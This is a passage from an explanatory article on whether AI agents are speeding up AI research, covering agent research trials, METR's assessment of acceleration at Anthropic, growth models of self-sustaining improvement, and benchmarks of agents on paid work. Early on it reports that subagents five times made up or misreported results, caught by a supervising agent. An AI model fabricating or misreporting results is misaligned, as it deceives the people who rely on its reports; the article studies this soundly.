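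The agents again judged the results badly, although they had plenty of criticism to work with. In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. Its reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, including the hand-picked data, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents gave all of these similar weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the claims were true but uninteresting. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

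The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, caught all five instances in which they made up or misreported results. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented data to make a paper look better.

### Research judgement

Kirgis and colleagues say the agents lacked judgement and creative problem solving, while some of their coauthors prefer to say that the agents locked themselves into an early belief. The missing ability includes knowing when an experiment is too weak to settle a question, which of twenty criticisms is fatal, and when to throw a week's work away.

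Scaffolding might be able to supply some of this, and the experiment included several attempts. The agents were supposed to explore for 48 hours before they started writing, but a subagent could waive the rule if it decided they had explored enough. The agents could also have handed the problem to a subagent whose context left out the failed approaches, but they rarely did, though they used subagents constantly for other purposes. After the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the logs and asked it to improve the scaffolding. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of them seemed to address the underlying problems. The loops that rewrote their own scaffolding more successfully had a score to guide them.

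A different model and harness didn't help much either. Kirgis and colleagues reran the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex, using a setting that coordinates several agents. This run again relied on weak experiments and contributed nothing new, though it did find and use a real set of shifted data, where Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake from Opus, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

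This is direct evidence against the premise that some existing model can do every part of the work. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Two-thirds of the coauthors surveyed thought that the scaffolding's limits might explain a failure.

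The models tested were not the strongest of their time either. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in advanced AI research. Stronger models have come out since the study. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning wrote papers too poor to send to the graders, so performance at this kind of work improves with more reasoning.

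Developers may be able to train judgement through reinforcement learning, using AI reviewers' verdicts as the reward, if those reviewers can tell good research from bad. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the reviewers are good enough, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Even if such training worked, it would support only the weak version of the claim.

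### What the laboratories report

The last stage, deciding what to train, happens inside AI companies, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies publish. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page technical report on the models doesn't mention this contribution.

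In September, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the research priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. It aims to have one by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

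Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures work rather than progress, and the parts easiest to hand over may be the least important.

Anthropic has also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. More code doesn't mean proportionally more research, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on research output. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him,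 and the result depends heavily on his assumption about code quality. If AI writes longer programs to do the same thing, the true gain is smaller.

METR (2026) explains that reports of this kind are hard to use because companies tend to publicise the successes, and even a genuine success seldom shows how much the AI contributed compared with the people working with it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

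The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on computation, staffing, code and the test scores of unreleased models. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

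The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the index for Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, the company makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR's overall judgement is a factor of around 2 on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

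METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. It attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, tentatively about 80%. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19. AI would then account for about 7 of the 9 extra points. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This is plausible because progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which came from a new way of training.

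Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This conclusion matches the shadow evaluations quite closely, although the two groups studied different models with different methods.

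The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers statistical noise but not the choice of how to analyse the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that reasonable alternative analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the factor drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its figures show, which would make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

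The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also thinks progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later period look fast. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's own technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the factor at 1.7, and METR got a higher one by adding newer, unreleased models. As thezvi concedes, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress in the released models alone.

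The index also lags behind research progress because, as METR noted in July, a capability trend reflects better research only after a finished model shows the benefit. If AI helped more in October than in the spring, some of that help has yet to appear in the index.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

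METR was able to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration.

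The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy depends on such estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR thinks those models may have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed-up in the coming weeks, including where it stands against that policy.

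### How the findings fit together

The numbers from inside Anthropic look inconsistent until one asks what each of them counts:

| Factor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 12 | How much more productive staff say they are with the best internal model |
| 8 | Code merged per day, compared with 2021–2024 |
| More than 2 | A researcher's effective output, as Kwa infers it from the code |
| 1.9 | Growth of the capability index, compared with the period before October 2025 |
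| 1.4 | The same growth when METR includes other companies' models |

The first figure is the weakest. It comes from informal Slack polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

Even if the staff were right, the company as a whole would not move 12 times as fast. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of a project $k$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

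$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

With $k = 12$ and $f = 0.55$, that comes to about 2. Even if AI did its 55% of the project instantly, the factor would be only 2.2, because people would still do the other 45% at the old speed. The true fraction is unknown, and these values are only illustrative. But with values like these, agents can take over nearly all the engineering, as they did in the shadow evaluations, while the pace of progress only doubles.

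The same reasoning explains how agents can speed up research even if they fail at it on their own. At Anthropic, people decide which experiments are worth running and notice when a result is too weak to trust. Kirgis and colleagues ran agents for six days without anyone doing this work, and the agents kept working competently in directions that a researcher would have abandoned.

Another difference between the two studies is that METR's index covers well-specified tasks, while the shadow evaluations use open questions. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the progress at leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from raising well-chosen scores, agents could automate a great deal of AI development even with poor judgement. If the important advances come from noticing that everyone is raising the wrong score, engineering will get cheaper and the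 people who choose the research direction will matter more.

None of the acceleration at Anthropic is evidence for the strong version of the claim, because the models kept changing. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models behind the recent gains. Their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. Researchers used each new model to help build later ones. Staff who reported being 12 times as productive in October had reported about half that gain a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. The company's scaffolding probably improved over the same months, and the public evidence doesn't separate the effect of better scaffolding from that of better models. It also doesn't show how fast Anthropic would have moved if its researchers had spent the year using the models of October 2025.

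## Whether the improvement loop can sustain itself

If agents gained the judgement they lacked in those tests and could do all AI research without people, progress would almost certainly speed up sharply, because a company can run far more agents than it can hire researchers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Each software improvement lets the same chips run more or better agents, but it also tends to make the next improvement harder to find, because the easier ideas usually get used first. After the initial jump, progress would keep accelerating only if the gain from more or better agents outweighed this growing difficulty.

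### The growth model

Let $S$ be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips, and let $R$ be research effort. Leaving out a constant, the standard model gives the growth rate of $S$ as

$$g = R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}.$$

As before, the exponent $\lambda$ describes how much faster a larger team finishes a job. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling $S$ doubles the number of agents the chips can run, so $R$ grows in proportion to $S$. The growth rate is then proportional to $S^{\lambda - \beta}$, and growth accelerates only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

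Take $\beta = 0.7$. If $\lambda = 1$, each doubling of $S$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.3}$, an increase of about 23%. If $\lambda = 0.4$, each doubling multiplies it by $2^{-0.3}$, a decrease of about 19%. Suppose the first doubling takes six months in both cases. Software then becomes a thousand times better in a little over two years in the first case and in about fifteen years in the second. (In the first case, $S$ would become infinite after 32 months, so the model has to break down before then.)

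Software can improve very quickly even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself. In an example from Eth and Davidson, full automation cuts the software doubling time to one month, but progress then slows, and the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think leading systems were already improving at roughly that rate from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

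### Estimates of the loop's strength

Eth and Davidson combine the two exponents into one number, $r$, which is how many times software doubles each time total research to date doubles. With steady growth, $r = \lambda/\beta$, so the loop sustains itself if $r$ is above 1. In the two cases above, $r$ is about 1.4 and 0.6.

To estimate $r$ from history, they compare how fast algorithms improved with how fast research on them grew. For algorithms in general, efficiency rose by a median of 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an $r$ of about 4. For narrower fields, they use estimates from Epoch AI:

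| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, although its plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust for what the figures leave out. Scaffolding and faster ways of running models might double $r$, and so might new abilities that don't show up as efficiency, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. Holding hardware constant lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, and they conclude that a self-sustaining loop is "at least decently likely".

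That conclusion depends heavily on the upward adjustments, which are guesses. The allowance for constant hardware halves the range. Halving the unadjusted figure for image recognition gives 0.7, which is too low to sustain the loop.

Alan Chan and colleagues, whose 2026 paper Naam describes, assume larger returns, with software improving 2.6 times as fast when research labour doubles. This makes $\lambda$ about 1.4. With $\beta = 0.7$, each doubling of $S$ would then raise the growth rate by 60%. A $\lambda$ above 1 means that two equal groups of researchers achieve more than twice as much as one, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 for teams of agents. Such a high $\lambda$ would be easier to defend if the extra labour came from smarter researchers instead of more of them.

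Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, are more cautious. They calculate from existing data that the feedback loops in AI progress are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They measure a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities around it, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose 10% better software yields 8% more research, which in turn yields 4% better software. The elasticities are 0.8 and 0.5, and their product is 0.4, so the next rounds add 1.6%, then 0.64%, and the gains die out at a total of about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last. Wu and colleagues call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation and list the data that AI companies would need to publish for a better one.

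*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that $S$ combines. More capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI can do more work on the same chips, but only on tasks it can already do. In Tadepalli's model, the loop needs both to improve fast enough, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough and that efficiency is right at the threshold. With values drawn at random from plausible ranges, the loop sustained itself in 49% of runs. The biggest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency improves.

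Naam's estimate is the most pessimistic. He thinks the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, which means a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 if the threshold is 1. That is well below the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, though his figure may not be on the same scale as $r$.

Two of Naam's inputs come from OpenAI. The first is the length of the real research tasks its models can complete without help. Naam reports that in the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. Based on benchmark scores, he would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to handle tasks of about four hours. This shortfall is a good reason to doubt that full automation is close, but it doesn't show how strong the improvement loop would be once agents could do all the work.

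The second input is more relevant to the loop's strength. OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose by only 60%. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, each doubling of tokens gave about 7% more experiments (an exponent of about 0.1). However, a shortage of chips or of people to supervise the work may have limited the number of experiments, and the experiments may also have become better.

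### What METR's finding changes

METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, cites Naam's argument from September that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress. METR's finding contradicts this, at least for one company and for well-specified tasks. It does not change the two OpenAI inputs.

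But a doubled growth rate doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. In the growth model, a single increase in research effort raises the growth rate only once. If effort then stays at the new level and $\beta = 0.7$, the growth rate falls by 38% each time $S$ doubles. Refuting Naam would require evidence that the growth rate keeps rising without a matching increase in chips or staff.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks it might. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to how much faster the researchers themselves must be working:

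1. Capability depends on both software and training computation. If only software sped up, it had to speed up by more than capability did, perhaps by a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour gets a boost, that boost has to be the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about 10 times.

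Her guess is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but both numbers are very uncertain. If the boost to labour keeps growing fast enough, the acceleration could continue. She says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the third step also supports Naam's case, because it means a company needs ever more help from AI to avoid slowing down again.

Others doubt that AI caused the speed-up. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports in *Iron Makes Iron* that sceptics pointed to the redacted data and to Anthropic's spending on computing power, which seemed to be growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but chips are also used to run experiments and agents. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.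 Outsiders can't check this because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis.

Naam wrote in September that better data could change his conclusion. Smith's article, published two weeks after METR's report, presents Naam's original arguments and mentions no reply from him. It also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find. This finding alone shows only that $\beta$ is above zero, which Eth and Davidson also assume. The dispute is over whether $\beta$ is larger than $\lambda$.

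### How many researchers a project can use

The growth model assumes that the same $\lambda$ applies however large $R$ becomes. It therefore implies that a robot factory with enough engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, uses this example to show that the model is incomplete. The engineers would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over, and some of these steps can't start until others have finished.

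Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a second input that he calls *parallelisation technology*. This is whatever lets people or agents divide up research, work on it at the same time and put the results back together. For the factory, it could be an accurate simulator in which many engineers test changes at once. For AI research, one of his examples is Anthropic's software for teams of agents. If $P$ is the most research effort that this technology can put to use, effective research is

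$$R_{\text{eff}} = \min(R, P).$$

What happens after automation then depends on how fast $P$ grows:

- If $P$ grows at least as fast as research effort, it doesn't hold anything back, and the standard result still applies.
- If $P$ grows more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology being improved, growth still explodes, but later.
- If $P$ grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

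Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.7$, so the loop would normally accelerate, but $P$ is the bottleneck and grows only with the square root of $S$. Each doubling of $S$ then increases useful research by 41% instead of 100%, and the growth rate falls by 13%.

Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in $P$, because new agents can start with the same knowledge as the old ones and read each other's experiment logs without years of training. But $P$ would still be a ceiling, and raising it further takes research that has the same limits. He also says that automation could speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of agents, for example by giving each agent better judgement.

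Nobody knows how fast $P$ can grow. Historical data are little help, because a lack of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Keeping the problem and the period the same would help separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Researchers could then repeat the test with better coordination software to see whether it changes the point at which extra agents stop helping.

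Microsoft Research's test with up to 1,024 agents did something like the first half of this, but it used only one method of coordination and a program that people had already written. Even the full experiment might overestimate how well the loop would work for leading AI models, because they take months to train and NanoGPT takes minutes.

### Computing power and waiting time

Agents that do all the thinking still need chips to test their ideas. Most of the historical progress in Eth and Davidson's data happened while computing power was growing quickly, so they may credit researchers with some progress that came from that growth. Researchers may also have found easy improvements each time larger machines made a new scale of model possible. With a fixed stock of chips, those easy improvements would run out.

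If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, doubling the number of agents without giving them more computing power for experiments raises research output by only roughly 41%. With $\beta = 0.7$, a loop that would otherwise have had $\lambda = 1$ then slows down. But if better software also halves the computing power each experiment needs, the agents can run twice as many, and the loop accelerates again. The outcome therefore depends on how far software progress reduces the computing power needed for the experiments that matter.

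Eth and Davidson are fairly optimistic about this. Agents could test ideas on small models and predict the results for large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. They could also remove bugs before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but each experiment still takes time because every step of a training run starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop its *generation time*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

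Growth could still be enormous without meeting that condition. If each generation took two months, there would be six in a year. Doubling software quality each time would make it 64 times better, and quadrupling it would make it 4,096 times better. Ord points out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, and he thinks people have neglected this possibility.

Eth and Davidson argue that companies could reduce the wait for each new model by shortening training runs. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining 10 to train a better model. Each generation would then improve less than it could have. They think training time would probably delay a self-sustaining loop without preventing it, though they regard the question as open.

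### What the loop improves

A loop could sustain itself and still improve only some abilities. Wu and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can improve without broad ones improving.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that the improvement loop is likely to stall. AI gets good at what it can practise, he says, but most work outside programming has been written about without any record of people actually doing it. Learning more from each example wouldn't make up for this lack of examples. Simulations wouldn't either, because researchers shut inside a data centre can't tell whether a simulated customer behaves like a real one. Even in programming, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on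 SWE-bench.

Reed admits that parts of his argument are guesses. The obvious objection is that automated researchers might invent a way for AI to learn quickly on the job, and so pick up the missing skills after release. He replies that the researchers would need a varied set of real problems to tell whether such a method worked. Smith quotes Patel arguing the opposite about AI research itself, which Patel thinks resembles mathematics because agents can check their results and practise thousands of times. Both could be right, since AI might get far better at raising benchmark scores while learning to manage a company only as fast as companies let it try.

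### The loop with fixed models

The strong version of the claim removes the most important part of the loop, which is improving the underlying model. If the weights can't change, $S$ can rise only through better scaffolding and more efficient software for running the model. These can make agents cheaper or more numerous and help them make better use of the abilities they already have.

Research effort would therefore grow mainly by adding agents, which brings the weakest returns. If $\lambda$ is between 0.5 and 0.7, as Ord estimates, and $\beta$ is 0.7, each doubling of the number of agents leaves the growth rate unchanged at best and cuts it by 13% at worst. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for scaffolding alone, so this calculation is only an illustration. But $\beta$ would have to be lower than in the earlier examples for the loop to speed up.

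There is also a limit to how cheap a fixed model can become to run. If an agent uses 10,000 tokens on a task, halving that number ten times would leave it about ten tokens, which is hardly enough to state an answer. Better software can also cut the cost of each token, but the chips must still do the model's calculations.

Fixed models do have the advantage of speed. Eth and Davidson note that work on prompts and scaffolding needs little computing power and no long training runs, and they give a higher $r$ if such work can produce large gains. Weco's loop tested 99 rewrites in eight days, less time than a single large training run usually takes. Better orchestration also counts as parallelisation technology, so a team of fixed models could raise Trammell's ceiling by improving how it divides its own work.

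That would do less to make the agents think differently from one another. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein. He expects AI teams to become more diverse through fine-tuning and continual learning, but developers can't fine-tune a model while keeping it fixed.

In Tadepalli's result, the loop requires gains in capability as well as efficiency. Existing models can't yet do all of AI research, and with their weights fixed, scaffolding would have to supply the missing research judgement. The generous scaffolding in the shadow evaluations failed to do so.

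## How agents do on complete pieces of paid work

Even if fixed models can't improve AI, they might still be able to do ordinary jobs, most of which need less judgement than research. Paid work differs from many tests of models, which use questions with known answers. For example, a tree-care company wanted an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds and supplied only a recording of the voiceover. Whoever took the job had to decide what to show, draw it, match it to the recording and deliver a video that played properly. There was no answer key, one bad step could spoil the rest, and the client had to be willing to accept the result.

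In office jobs, the facts an employee needs may also be scattered among hundreds of irrelevant files, and a manager's instructions often leave out something the employee has to notice and ask about.

### Freelance projects

The advertisement is one of 240 projects that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) used to test AI agents in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, accompanying files and the freelancer's finished work. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, videos, music and data analysis. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 29 hours and $633.

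Three people compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether it was at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share that passed is the *automation rate*. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Those six were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 out of a total of nearly $144,000. Evaluators found that 46% of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete (one video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes), and 18% had corrupted or unusable files.

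The test setup may have made the first agents look less capable than they were. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that they had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In the latest round, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours and a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs. A second agent, acting as a critic, opened the working agent's files, compared them with the brief and sent them back until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

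In this setup, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or 38 projects. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Fable 5 still led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard in late July 2026. That ranking predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current models may do better.

Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount on all 240 projects, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The true figure is lower because most runs stayed under the limit, but a client would also have to pick out the 38 accepted results from the 240.

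An AI judge can't yet do that sorting. The Center for AI Safety built one and set its threshold so that it accepted about the right share of older models' work. It then accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human evaluators accepted 8.3%, so the evaluators must have rejected more than half of the projects it accepted. For GPT-5.5, the share was nearly two-thirds.

For example, one client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect it to notice this, and operating such programs is one of the things agents do worst. A critic agent that can't use the software would also have trouble noticing the flaw. This seriously weakens the premise that a verifier catches the errors,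 at least for work that has to look or sound right.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

The results look very different on *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. One is to prepare a price quotation for a buyer of medical equipment, and another is to write up an insurance investigation from two field reports. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

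Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes how experts compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. At the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47%, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the professional on 74% of tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

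Some of these gains may not carry over to new tasks. Mercor, a company that sells evaluation data, wrote tasks in the style of GDPval and kept them private. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the private ones, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 85.2% and 57.8%. Fable 5's score fell less, from 78.6% to 65.3%, which moved it from last to first among the five models listed. Harder questions could explain a general fall, but the change in order suggests that some models are better suited to the public tasks than to this kind of work in general. Mercor doesn't say how it scored the answers, and it has an interest in showing that private tests are worth buying.

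### Simulated offices

Both benchmarks give an agent the files it needs and little else. *TheAgentCompany*, an early attempt at something closer to an office, simulates a small software firm with its own websites for code, files, project plans and chat. According to *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), it has 175 tasks from roles that include software engineering, human resources and finance. The agent can message colleagues, played by language models, for information. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) explains that a script checks each of these tasks at several points and gives partial credit for unfinished work.

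The best agent in *TheAgentCompany* (2024) completed 30% of the tasks without help. It could do many of the simpler ones but not the longer and harder ones. Newer models have long since overtaken the models tested.

Mercor's more recent *APEX-Agents* (2026) tests agents on 480 tasks in 33 simulated workplaces. Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote the tasks and filled the workplaces with files, many of them irrelevant. In one task, the agent must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folders also hold privacy laws from elsewhere and another client's files. An AI judge checks the result against a list of criteria. At the launch in January, the best scores were 27.3% for banking, 25.9% for law and 22.7% for consulting.

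Progress since then has been fast. In early September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* reported scores of 67.3% for GPT-6 Astra on consulting and 55.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 on banking. A later Mercor ranking puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% overall, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%. Mercor revised the benchmark during the year, so the launch scores may not be strictly comparable with the latest ones. Scores also depend on the harness. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) says its own scores on these tasks can't be compared with Mercor's, because the leaderboard uses the highest reasoning settings and newer tools.

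An employer would also care about consistency. Mercor (2026) gave models tasks whose details were buried in messy communications and ran each task four times. The same model would find and make sense of the right messages in one run but not look for them in another. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, but it succeeded in all four runs on only 56.3% of tasks.

### Why the scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of GDPval tasks but only 6% of freelance projects. Both figures come from people comparing its work with a professional's, so the scoring explains little of the difference. The tools don't explain it either, since GPT-5.5 had a very generous setup for the freelance projects. This table compares the benchmarks, using Brand and Burnham's figures for the tasks and for February 2026:

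| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts and made harder for models |
| Usual output | Video, audio, designs, 3D models | Text and office files | Text answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones as well |
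| Judge | People | People | AI with a list of criteria |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Latest best score | 15.8% | 84.9% | 82.4% |

Agents' performance seems to depend most on the type of output. They are much better at writing reports and filling in spreadsheets than at making videos and 3D models, which requires them to operate unfamiliar software and judge what they see or hear.

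Project length is a less convincing explanation. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take people about four times as long as GDPval tasks, but agents did no worse on the long projects than on the short ones. For example, agents still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do fairly quickly, but they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons depend on longer tasks being harder, so they don't work on this benchmark.

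Windfall Trust suggests that freelance briefs are vaguer than GDPval's detailed instructions, which may be part of the explanation. But Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief and its files contained enough information to do the work, and asked the freelancers for anything missing.

The choice of projects also affects the score. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming, which agents often do well. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work that involves dealing with a client or working in a team. A score of 4% or 16% therefore doesn't estimate how much remote work AI can do.

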